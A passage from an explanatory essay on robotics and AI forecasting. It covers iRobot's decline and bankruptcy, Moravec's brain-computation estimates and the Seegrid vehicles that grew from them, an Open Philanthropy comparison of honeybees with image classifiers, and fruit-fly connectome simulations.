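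The sensors also got much cheaper. Lautier's *iRobot dévoile 9 nouveaux Roomba, premier lancement depuis le rachat* describes the range iRobot announced in 2026. The Plus models, which start at 499 euros, navigate by lidar, and the more advanced ones also use image recognition to spot cables and shoes. A complete robot with position sensing now costs far less than the sensing alone would have added to the price of the first Roomba.

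None of this refutes Jones, who expected falling costs to make more kinds of robot worthwhile. But it does show that his claim rules out very little, because no successful product could be a counterexample if intelligence that customers will pay for doesn't count as superfluous. A more useful version is that the cheapest machine that does the job well enough tends to win, and that customers expect more as parts get cheaper. Adding an arm to a robot vacuum would be a good test. A robot that recognises a shoe can drive around it, while one with an arm could pick the shoe up and clean underneath. Customers would have to find the arm worth paying for even though they could pick up the shoe themselves.

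iRobot's other products failed this kind of test. Association for Advancing Automation's *iRobot's Next Chapter* lists a gutter cleaner, a mop and a pool scrubber, none of which really caught on. The company worked on a robot lawnmower for more than a decade, unveiled it in 2019 and postponed it indefinitely in 2020. Cohen says that many of the unreleased products needed lower costs. Mowing itself was a reasonable choice, since Jones counts Husqvarna's Automower among the few robots that succeeded impressively. But skill at crossing a carpet did not give iRobot a cheap route into gutters or lawns. Each job needed a new machine, which is a serious disadvantage of narrow systems as a business.

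### Why iRobot went bankrupt

iRobot filed for Chapter 11 on 14 December 2025. This is the American procedure that lets a company restructure its debts while it goes on trading. Investors had valued iRobot at $3.56 billion in 2021 and now valued it at about $140 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy protection in the US* (2025). Picea, the Chinese company that made most of its vacuums, had bought up its main loan. Picea agreed to cancel the $190 million left on that loan, plus $74 million that iRobot owed it for manufacturing, in exchange for the whole company.

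iRobot (2026) announced on 23 January that the takeover was complete. It is now a private company, still based in Massachusetts, with a separate American subsidiary to protect the data its robots collect in American homes. It is also still launching products. In September it unveiled the Roomba Duo, which iRobot (2026) describes as its first dual-unit robot vacuum.

Competition caused much of iRobot's decline. The company once had more than 80% of the global market, according to Jiemian's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*. But its best models cost over $1,000, roughly three times as much as comparable Chinese ones. Chinese rivals also had lidar and docks that washed the mop, while iRobot released its first combined vacuum and mop only in 2022, more than five years late. ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation* reports that iRobot's global share had fallen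 below 10% by early 2025, although Wong put its 2024 share at about 42% in the United States and 65% in Japan. In Rogelberg's *‘It’s a cage match’* (2025), Angle blamed the lost market share mainly on a competitive Chinese market that favoured domestic products.

He has also blamed the regulators. Amazon agreed in August 2022 to buy iRobot for about $1.7 billion, but the companies abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators signalled their opposition. iRobot received a $94 million termination fee. But according to Selyukh (2025), it had borrowed $200 million to keep operating during the review, and Cohen says innovation stopped while the deal was pending.

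Tariffs came last and were probably the least important factor. iRobot made vacuums for the US market in Vietnam, and a 46% American tariff on Vietnamese goods raised the company's costs by $23 million in 2025. It had already lost $145 million in 2024.

The debt and the tariffs would have hurt a maker of ordinary vacuum cleaners just as badly. Only the competition had anything to do with intelligence, and the complaint there was that iRobot's maps were too slow, its prices too high and its mops too late. Robot vacuums still sell well, and Picea alone has made more than 20 million.

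iRobot invented the product, spent more than two decades improving it and sold over 50 million robots, but it could no longer charge a premium once other companies offered something similar for a third of the price. An investor could reasonably conclude that a useful single-purpose machine is not enough to secure a profit, even if many people want one.

### Whether insect methods scale up

Brooks had hoped his methods would lead to much more than robot vacuum cleaners. People who heard his talks often told him that the methods couldn't scale up to some higher ability, implying that researchers should go back to symbols. He replied that it would be unfair to complain that a medical diagnosis program can't climb mountains, and nobody does. He wrote that it would also be unfair to claim that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He admitted that papers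 like his claimed to have found the foundation of all intelligence. But the advocates of symbols made an equally grand claim and still got to work towards it gradually, so he thought his side should have the same chance.

This is a good defence of a research programme, but not evidence that the programme will succeed. Brooks acknowledged that researchers had to solve several problems soon, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate (Herbert's arm already used 15) and how to automate the design of new ones.

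His best evidence that the approach could grow was a robot called Toto, which made maps without any central store of information. Whenever Toto recognised a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, an unused behaviour became tied to that place and formed links with the behaviours for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activity spread from that place along the links and guided the robot from landmark to landmark.

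Toto worked, but it also showed that the world can serve as its own model only for what a robot can sense at the moment. A robot in the bedroom can't sense the kitchen, so it needs stored information to get there when its owner sends it. Roombas eventually needed maps for the same reason.

Work on insect-like robots never led to the higher abilities. In the 1990s Brooks turned to human-level intelligence with Cog, a humanoid robot that he hoped would pick up common sense through its own body and senses. Work on it had stopped by 2003. The AI systems that now prove theorems never went through an insect-like stage. This counts against Brooks's view that reasoning must rest on an ability to move and survive, unless the systems got that grounding from human text. In 2019 he still insisted that machines won't become truly intelligent without physically engaging with the world. But a body isn't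 enough in his view. Fortune's *iRobot* reports that he has called Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

Brooks's approach has lasted better for movement, where he began. The record-setting running robot built by Tao and colleagues also turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second, without using a map. Unlike in Brooks's robots, reinforcement learning finds the rules, which partly automates their design, as he wanted. The drawback is that the rules end up mixed together in one network, whereas Brooks could add a layer to a working robot without changing the ones below.

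## Hans Moravec's forecast of robots from lizard to human level

While Brooks started with insects to see how far he could get, Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, predicted what robots would be able to do and by when. He expected companies to build robots with the competence of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, and to make money at every stage. If he was right, nobody has to choose between animal-level and human-level machines, because sales of the first will pay for the second.

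Robots barely improved between 1960 and 1990, although computers kept getting cheaper. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, attributed this to how laboratories used the savings. They bought cheaper computers and more of them, while the power available to each AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second), which he estimated was less than an insect has. In the 1990s the figure rose to 1,000 MIPS, and robots began to map unfamiliar offices and drive across whole countries.

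### From a retina to a brain

To work out how much power an animal's skills would take, Moravec needed a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers had already copied. He chose the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement before anything reaches the rest of the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

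1. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, about ten times a second. That makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes

$$10^{7} \times 100 = 10^{9} \text{ instructions per second} = 1{,}000 \text{ MIPS}.$$

The next step was to scale up by the amount of tissue. The retina's processing layer weighs about 0.02 grams, so a whole gram, which is what Moravec allowed for a rat's brain, comes to

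$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.02} = 50{,}000 \text{ MIPS}.$$

A human brain weighs about 1,500 grams, which gives 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. This figure is the bottom of the range Erdil reached by counting synapses.

Moravec called the jump from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation", and he changed his method for making it over time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and got one trillion per second. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started from the retina and scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave ten trillion. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. This raised the target tenfold but hardly moved the date, because computing was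 getting cheaper faster than he had expected. He thought a $1,000 machine would reach the new figure by about 2030.

Moravec checked his estimate of the human brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

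### Four generations of robot

Moravec then used these numbers to forecast a sequence of products. In about 2000, he expected the lizard-like robot by 2010 and the human-like one by 2040. In *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), he doubled or tripled his estimates of the computing power each robot would need and moved the dates about a decade later. The table gives the original power estimates and the revised dates.

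| Robot | Power (MIPS) | What it was to do | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard-like | 5,000 | Run programs for almost any simple chore, without adapting | 2020 |
| Mouse-like | 100,000 | Get better at its jobs with practice | about 2033 |
| Monkey-like | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation and learn by imitation | about 2043 |
| Human-like | 100 million | Reason in the abstract about the world around it | about 2053 |

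The animal names are loose. At 50,000 MIPS per gram, the mouse-like robot has two grams of brain, twice what Moravec allowed a rat.

The lizard-like robot would be as big as a person, but it could handle only situations its programmers had foreseen. The mouse-like robot would have several ways to do each step, such as gripping a handle from above or below. Separate programs would send it a positive signal for finishing quickly or keeping its battery charged, and a negative one for breaking something, and it would come to favour the choices that had gone well. This is a form of reinforcement learning. The monkey-like robot would make many of its mistakes in simulation instead. Its simulator would model the weight and texture of objects, where they belong, and what people want, so the robot could explain that it had put candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners.

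Computers could already do some abstract reasoning, but Moravec put it last because he thought the symbols in a reasoning program meant nothing until a person interpreted them. For example, a medical diagnosis program needs someone to examine the patient and type in the symptoms. The human-like robot would combine a reasoning program with the monkey-level robot's simulator, which would connect the program's symbols to real things.

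Moravec also explained why he expected companies to develop robots through these levels. In a 1998 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, published in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson 1998), he argued that an ordinary computer can leave the hard parts of a problem to its user, who looks at the world, types in the facts and acts on the answer. A robot has to do those parts itself, so any improvement in its perception makes it a better product. He expected industrial robots to pay for the development of a $1,000 vacuum cleaner that learned its way around the house. Later vacuum cleaners would have arms for dusting and picking things up, and these machines would lead to the universal robot. He expected robotics to become much bigger than the information industry.

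### Why factories didn't want insect-like robots

The existing business gave little reason to expect this plan to work. Driverless carts had pulled loads around warehouses since 1954, and most still followed signal wires buried in concrete floors. Installing the wires cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fixed the routes, so the carts were worthwhile only in large factories that rarely changed.

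From the late 1980s, small companies sold robots that needed no guide wires because they steered by bar codes on the walls and by features such as corners and doorways. Plenty of factories wanted to automate transport, floor cleaning and security patrols. But with about 10 MIPS, a robot could track only a few hand-picked landmarks on each stretch of its route, and an expert had to choose them and tune the program. Most buyers lost interest when they realised they would need this expensive, hard-to-find expert every time they changed a route. The robots often cost over $50,000, and Moravec says no company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. The much simpler Bell & Howell Mailmobile, which delivered office mail by following a line of invisible fluorescent paint, sold far better, with about 3,000 sold since the late 1970s.

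Buyers also wanted reliability. In Moravec's experience, they routinely rejected a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then wedged itself in a corner, rolled over someone's foot or fell down the stairs. If it ran for six months before its first serious mistake, they forgave it, much as they would an employee who took a sick day. Robots on fixed routes could run that long because engineers had spent years fixing their failures, starting with the most common. The best robots that made their own maps ran for only days before getting confused. A robot that gets lost every three days would have to fail about sixty times less often to last six months.

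Moravec blamed two-dimensional maps, in which two corridors can look the same and a table may not appear at all if the sensor scans below its top. His own program divided a room into about eight million small cubes and used pairs of camera images to collect evidence on whether each cube was empty or full. It also tuned how much weight it gave that evidence. If a cube contains part of a chair, cameras in different places should record the same colour there, so the program adjusted its settings until the colours matched as closely as possible. The program needed about 1,000 MIPS of computing power, which he compared to a guppy's.

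Moravec planned to sell the program in a "navigation head" the size of a basketball, which would fit onto vehicles that factories already used. A worker would lead the vehicle along a new route once, and no expert would have to visit. He counted 10,000 driverless carts, 100,000 cleaning machines and perhaps a million forklift trucks as candidates.

### Seegrid

In February 2003, Moravec and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid in Pittsburgh to build such vehicles. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vision* describes their trucks as running without wires, tapes or lasers.

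Seegrid's sales were slow. By November 2015, it had sold about 300 machines at $100,000 each, according to Fortune (2015), or about $30 million in more than twelve years. The company had filed for Chapter 11 in October 2014 with over $45 million of debt, after its two largest shareholders went to court over its future. They were a group led by a former chief executive and the grocery chain Giant Eagle, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Robotics Vehicle Firm Files for Chapter 11*. Giant Eagle paid for Seegrid's exit from bankruptcy and became its majority owner, according to TribLive.

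Seegrid's vehicles had covered almost 2 million miles by 2019. Seegrid (2026) now reports 20 million miles, with more than 2,500 vehicles at over 200 sites and no recordable safety incident. That record is impressive by the standards of the six-month test, but the fleet is only about a quarter of one percent of the million forklifts Moravec had in mind.

Seegrid has also moved away from Moravec's belief in cameras. In 2003 he expected laser scanners, then about $5,000 each, to get cheaper only slowly. ABI Research's *Vision as the Future of Perception for Mobile Robotics* found that the most successful makers of mobile robots generally combined a laser scanner with a camera, while Seegrid was among the few that relied on cameras alone. In 2020 Seegrid bought a start-up that worked on lidar and deep learning, and Seegrid's trucks now use lidar as well as cameras. iRobot also chose to rely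 on cameras and later abandoned that approach.

More than 25 years after Moravec complained about route programmers, people still teach the trucks their routes, though MHL News' *Material Handling AMR* says a current model can cope with changes to as much as 60% of a building's layout. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester says most automation in factories and logistics is either remote-controlled or follows "a laboriously programmed set of instructions".

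### How the forecast has done

Moravec was right about computing power. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, a list of interview questions drafted with AI models, calls his 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate". Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for human-level AI by 2010, and Virginia Tech built one in 2004 from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Some people remember the forecast as a failure, and Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Hans Moravec* quotes the mistaken claim that he predicted human-level AI itself by 2010. By his later, higher estimate of the human brain's computing power, a single data-centre chip now matches it, though the chip costs far more than $1,000.

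Robot vacuum cleaners also arrived, but not in the order Moravec forecast. He had expected home robots to use spatial perception first developed for industrial robots, but the first Roomba had no map and hardly any computing power. Vacuums that map their surroundings and empty themselves at a dock, much as he described, came later, but they did not develop into general household robots.

Of Moravec's forecasts, the lizard-like robot is the clearest miss. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he thought the next decade's computers should make reptile-like machines possible. The forecast date then slipped to 2010 and later to 2020. As of late 2026, no robot is general enough to do almost any simple chore. Companies sell person-sized robots, but these can still fail at stairs and doorways.

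Language models reached adult-level reasoning without passing through the lizard, mouse or monkey levels. Moravec expected abstract reasoning to come last, in the fourth generation of robots, but it arrived before the first generation. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he told New York magazine his 1988 prediction was more or less on track. That is fair for the date of human-level reasoning, but his account of how robots would get there has been much less accurate.

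### Why the lizard is late

Moravec's conversion rate may have been wrong, and a lizard's brain may do much more computation than 5,000 MIPS. Anders Sandberg, who commented on his paper alongside Hanson, estimated the human brain's computing power from the links between groups of neurons in the cortex. He assumed 100 trillion links, each carrying 100 signals a second, with one instruction per signal. That comes to 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the human brain.

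If computing power doubled every year, as it did in the 1990s, a hundredfold error in the conversion rate would delay the lizard robot by about seven years, from 2010 to 2017. A chip that meets Moravec's figure for a human has 20,000 times the power he estimated for a lizard. A laboratory could connect a robot to that chip by radio, as Shakey's builders did with their mainframe, and would have enough power even if the lizard estimate were thousands of times too low. A bad conversion rate might therefore explain some of the delay, but it can't explain why the robot still doesn't exist.

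Another possibility is that nobody knew what program to run. Wlodzislaw Duch, a physicist who also commented in 1998, pointed out that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would make but had achieved little. Moravec replied that the robots around him kept improving as their computers did. That was good evidence that a lack of computing power had been holding them back, but it couldn't rule out other obstacles.

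Moravec expected people to write most of the missing software. Programmers would write an application for each chore, and thousands of them would build the simulator for the monkey-level robot. He told Sandberg that designs more specialised than neural networks seemed much better for robots. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026) reports that he now regards this as a key misjudgement. He had pictured advanced AI as a set of hand-coded modules and did not foresee networks that would learn their abilities from data.

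The fast-running robot built by Tao and colleagues supports the idea that the right method was missing. It learned its gait instead of having it programmed, using rewards, like Moravec's mouse, and practice in simulation, like his monkey. Moravec had assigned these techniques to later generations of robots, but they turned out to be useful for basic movement. However, the training ran thousands of simulated robots at once, which no laboratory could have done cheaply in 2000. Researchers could not discover that such methods worked until they had computers powerful enough to try them, so it is hard to separate the lack of software from the lack of computing power.

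A shortage of data probably explains more of the gap between robots and language models. Hanson asked Moravec whether progress would keep pace with hardware in fields where programs were limited by a lack of knowledge. Moravec agreed that intelligence needed terabytes of knowledge as well as speed, and that collecting it would take far more effort than anyone had yet made. He hoped a growing robot industry would supply that effort. But robots had to be useful before many people would buy them, and they needed the data to become useful. Language models avoided this problem because people had already written the text. Seegrid's 20 million miles are the kind of experience Moravec wanted, but they come from trucks moving pallets, so they are of little use for training a robot to fold laundry.

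Weak demand is the explanation most relevant to the question of money. In 2003 Moravec valued the work of a vehicle's driver at $10 an hour. At that wage, a $100,000 truck has to replace 10,000 hours of driving to pay for itself, not counting repairs. That takes about five years of single shifts, or 14 months if the truck runs day and night. Such a truck suits large factories that never close, and their number is limited. Demand for cheap robots was stronger, as iRobot's 50 million sales show. Yet neither iRobot nor Seegrid earned enough from one kind of robot to pay for the next, more capable kind. When Seegrid raised $50 million in 2024, it planned to spend the money on more lift trucks.

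Moravec also misjudged who would pay for computing. In 1998 he asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He concluded that human-like machines would make economic sense only once their brains cost about $1,000. But in the same paper he noted that a factory could train a robot's software once on a very large computer and then copy it into any number of smaller machines. A company could then spread the fixed cost of training over all its customers. A reader, David Villa, suggested spending the $20 million anyway. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people believed it would pay off.

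## The honeybee compared with image classifiers, and the fruit fly simulated

Moravec's forecast depended on a conversion rate between nervous tissue and computing power. One way to test such a rate is to find an animal and a program that do the same task about equally well, and compare how much computation each uses. In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried this with the honeybee.

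She did it to check Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra assumed that such AI would need roughly as much computing power as a human brain. As evidence, she claimed that image-recognition programs were about as capable as bees on visual tasks and used a similar amount of computation.

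### What the bees did

Shor based the bee part of the comparison on a 2004 experiment at the Australian National University, in which bees flew through a maze of three chambers. A sample picture at the end of the first chamber had a small hole that the bee flew through. From the second chamber, the bee could see four pictures on the far wall of the third, each with a tube in its centre. Only the tube in the picture that matched the sample led to sugar water, and the researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its answer.

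The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, one of the four was always identical to the sample. The researchers changed the sample and shuffled the pictures every ten minutes, so the bees could not rely on remembering where the sugar had been. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They did just as well with sets of pictures they had never seen.

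Then the researchers removed the identical picture. The bee might see a familiar landscape as the sample, then have to choose among four new pictures, one of which was a different landscape. Nobody had trained the bees to do this, but they chose the right category about 60% of the time. One of the two bees with published individual scores got 29 out of 34 right on a set of pictures that was new to her.

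The bees chose at random when all the pictures were the same, so they weren't following the smell of sugar. They could also learn to tell apart two pictures from one category, so they weren't grouping landscapes merely because they all looked the same to them. But the bees may not have had anything like a concept of a landscape. Every landscape had blue sky above green or brown bush, so a bee could have relied on the horizon.

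Poor eyesight probably explains many of the bees' mistakes. Shor estimated that each picture covered only about 20 by 20 pixels of a bee's view. The bees scored no better when they only had to find an identical picture, which suggests that they had more trouble seeing the pictures than grouping them.

### The matching network

Shor then looked for a neural network that did a similar task. In "five-way one-shot" classification, a network receives one labelled picture from each of five categories and must decide which category a new picture belongs to. The bees' test had almost the same form, with the sample as the new picture and the four pictures on the wall as the examples.

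She chose a 2019 network tested on CIFAR-FS, a collection of pictures 32 pixels wide in a hundred categories, such as airplanes and cats. The first part of the network turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its features. The second part uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the categories. The network got 72.8% of its answers right, compared with 20% by chance.

Choosing among five options is harder than choosing among four, so Shor estimated that the bees, which scored 60% on their own task, would have scored about 55% on the network's. Published networks scored between about 70% and 90%, and she picked the weakest as the closest match to the bees. The bees' pictures may have been harder to tell apart, though, because the two kinds of flower looked much alike.

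### The arithmetic

For the network, Shor started from a related design with 18 layers, which needs about $5 \times 10^8$ FLOP to process a picture 112 pixels wide. The network she chose has 12 layers and takes smaller pictures, so she scaled the figure down by the number of layers and the area of the picture:

$$5 \times 10^{8} \times \frac{12}{18} \times \left(\frac{32}{112}\right)^{2} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{7} \text{ FLOP per picture}.$$

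(Shor's post has 122 in place of 112 and arrives at $2 \times 10^7$, which makes little difference.)

A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor assumed that they work like human ones and took her other figures from a report on the human brain by Joseph Carlsmith. Each synapse fires about 0.3 times a second, and imitating one firing takes about 10 FLOP. Working out when a neuron should fire takes another 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The whole brain therefore needs

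$$10^{9} \times 0.3 \times 10 \;+\; 10^{6} \times 10^{4} = 1.3 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning, so Shor counted a third of the total. She guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose, which gives about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per choice. That is about 800 times what the network uses, or 1,000 times with Shor's rounder numbers.

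### How much the gap means

Carlsmith gave very wide ranges for his figures. The table shows the calculation repeated with every figure at its lowest value and with every figure at its highest.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron to decide when to fire | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Whole bee brain, FLOP/s | $2 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
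| FLOP per choice | $3 \times 10^{8}$ | $2 \times 10^{10}$ | $2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Bee's use as a multiple of the network's | 12 | 800 | 67,000 |

The network uses less computation than the bee in every column, but the five seconds per decision is also a guess. Ten bees made about two visits each in a ten-minute test, which allows 30 seconds per visit, and Shor cut this to five "somewhat arbitrarily". If a bee decides in half a second, every multiple in the bottom row falls by a factor of ten, and at the low end the bee and the network use about the same amount of computation.

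The comparison is also unfair to the bee, as Shor acknowledged. Designers optimised the network for this one task, while a bee uses the same small brain to fly, forage and find its way home. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the post for his Alignment Newsletter, added that bees use their eyes to judge movement and depth as well as to classify things. He suggested that a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but land on it only 60%, because it sometimes wants to do something else. Shah guessed that Shor's factor of 1,000 should shrink to about 20 when applied to transformative AI.

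Bees also seem to have much better sample efficiency, meaning they need fewer examples to reach a given performance. Shor found that they usually learn a visual task from fewer than ten different pictures, though they may need to see each one many times. The network needed training on far more classification tasks before it could learn a new category from one picture. Evolution may have built useful knowledge about flowers and landscapes into bees' brains, and nobody knows how to count that as training.

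Shor concluded that the result supported Cotra's method, since a thousandfold gap wasn't large compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. But uncertainty that large makes the test easy to pass. Taken literally, the result moved Cotra's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035, though Shor advised moving it only to 2045.

The literal version also implied that transformative AI would need about a thousandth of the human brain's computing power. That looks doubtful, because Erdil found that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain. Shah's objection helps explain why. A network that only sorts small pictures can use very little computation, but we can infer little from that about how much a machine would need to match a bee's whole range of abilities, let alone a person's.

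### Seeing and steering by moving

A bee scans a picture while flying past it, whereas the network takes in the whole picture at once. *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, published in the journal eLife in 2025, simulates how scanning might help an animal with poor eyesight and few neurons.

The simulated bee views a pattern as five overlapping patches, each 75 pixels square. Its eye has 5,625 light sensors, and successive layers reduce their signals to the activity of about 50 neurons. Each of these neurons receives signals from five neurons in the previous layer, each delayed by a different amount, so signals from five successive moments arrive together. One neuron might respond most strongly to a vertical bar moving from left to right. These preferences form without reward as the model scans pictures of flowers and other natural scenes. When the researchers shuffled the pictures, the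 neurons didn't become selective in the same way.

A simulated mushroom body learns which patterns lead to a reward only after this step. Simulated bees could tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign after 100 exposures to each. This is much easier than sorting flowers and landscapes, and the journal's editors noted that the model deliberately simplifies the biology. But the model suggests that the third of the brain Shor counted could be too low a share, since much of the visual processing happens before signals reach the mushroom bodies. Counting the whole brain would triple the bee's total.

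Insects also use movement to steer. When a bee flies at speed $v$ past a wall at distance $d$ to its side, the wall sweeps across its view at a rate of

$$\omega = \frac{v}{d}.$$

If the left wall seems to move past a bee faster than the right one, the left wall is closer. The bee can therefore stay in the middle of a gap by keeping the two apparent speeds equal, without knowing its own speed or its distance from either wall. If it also keeps those apparent speeds constant, it slows down as the gap narrows. Engineers have used the same rules on small drones, which can't carry heavy sensors or powerful computers.

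For longer journeys, bees remember a series of views along the route. The GuideNav robot guide dog navigates in much the same way. Opteran, a company that grew out of honeybee research at the University of Sheffield, sells navigation software for robots and drones. Selling navigation software is a more plausible business than selling an artificial bee, because a drone maker can add the one ability it needs to a machine that is already useful.

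### From a wiring map to a simulation

These projects each use an idea from the bee but don't model most of the animal. Another approach is to copy an entire nervous system, in the hope of reproducing all its abilities at once, including those nobody understands.

Simulating the fruit fly starts with a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut the tissue into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a large table of how many synapses connect each neuron to every other.

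A table of connections doesn't do anything by itself. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned one into a working simulation of the brain of *Drosophila*, the fruit fly. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which works a bit like a leaking bucket. Incoming signals raise its voltage $v$, which otherwise drains back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45, the neuron fires and resets. In symbols,

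$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v + 52)}{20}, \qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{5},$$

where time is in milliseconds and $g$ is the input still arriving from other neurons. Whenever a connected neuron fires, $g$ jumps by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two. The jump is upwards if the sending neuron excites others and downwards if it inhibits them, which software predicts from the microscope images.

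Solving these equations shows that a single jump in $g$ raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump's size, because both $g$ and the voltage keep decaying. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to deliver their signals at the same moment.

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275, and took the rest from the map or from earlier work on flies. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists what the map leaves out, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. The simulation uses standard values for all of these.

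### Worms and flies

Those missing details matter a great deal in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the first animal to have its nervous system mapped. The worm has 302 neurons, and researchers in Cambridge published its connectome, a map of the connections between them, in 1986, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A project called OpenWorm has tried to simulate the animal, but after forty years with a complete map, no one has copied its nervous system faithfully. Shiu and colleagues cite recent recordings from living worms in which the wiring alone did not predict well how activity spreads. Part of the reason is that worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside the synapses, which don't appear on the map.

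The 2024 fly model, which has about 127,000 neurons, has worked surprisingly well. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. Shiu and colleagues stimulated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, and in every run this activated MN9, the neuron that drives the muscle lifting the largest segment of the proboscis. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the response depended on the specific wiring.

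They then used the model to predict things nobody knew. Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste neurons that respond to low concentrations of salt helped attract flies. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from extending its proboscis to strong sugar. The team genetically altered real flies so that light switched the neurons on, and the flies behaved as predicted. The team also used the model to identify the main neurons that make a fly clean its antennae when something touches them.

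Of the 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% were right. That figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of the predictions were easy. In one set of tests, the model predicted whether activating each of 106 types of neuron would make a real fly lift its proboscis. It was right about 101 of them, or 95%, but only 14 types had that effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. Without these tests, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%, which is still good for a model with one adjustable number.

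The fruit fly simulation's mistakes also revealed some of the model's limits. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas many real ones fire all the time. A real neuron can therefore cause an action by quieting another neuron that was suppressing that action. This can't happen in the model if the second neuron is already silent. The model also has no hunger, hormones or learning. Mineault points out that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and determines much of what the brain does, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. But a simulated bee that couldn't learn would have failed the maze experiment.

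### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae and then eating. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the simulation the first "whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

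The company's technical account is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team, which includes Shiu, combined his brain model with an existing model of a fly's body that has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and commands back to the body. The commands come from a handful of descending neurons, the cells that carry signals from the brain towards the body, while a real fly has more than 1,000 of these cells.

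| Behaviour | From the brain model | Added separately |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | A signal for forward speed | Leg movements, from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Turning | Activity in two kinds of steering neuron | A hand-picked rule for turning that activity into movement |
| Cleaning the antennae | The response of the grooming neurons | Virtual dust that triggers the touch neurons, and the leg movements |
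| Eating | Firing in MN9 | The link between that firing and the movement |
| Seeing | Activity fed in from a separate model of the visual system | Almost no effect on behaviour so far |

Eon Systems compares its approach to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This is reasonable, but it means that the wiring map mostly determined what the fly did and when, while other software computed how it moved. Brooks would have found this division odd, since he considered moving around the hard part. The company says its results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

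The 2024 map covered only the brain, but newer ones include more of the wiring for movement. One of them, published in Nature in June 2026, shows many local circuits that work together to coordinate the body, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. This resembles the decentralised control that Brooks gave his robots. In September, a team published a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The mapped system has 166,700 neurons and, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, 125 million synaptic connections.

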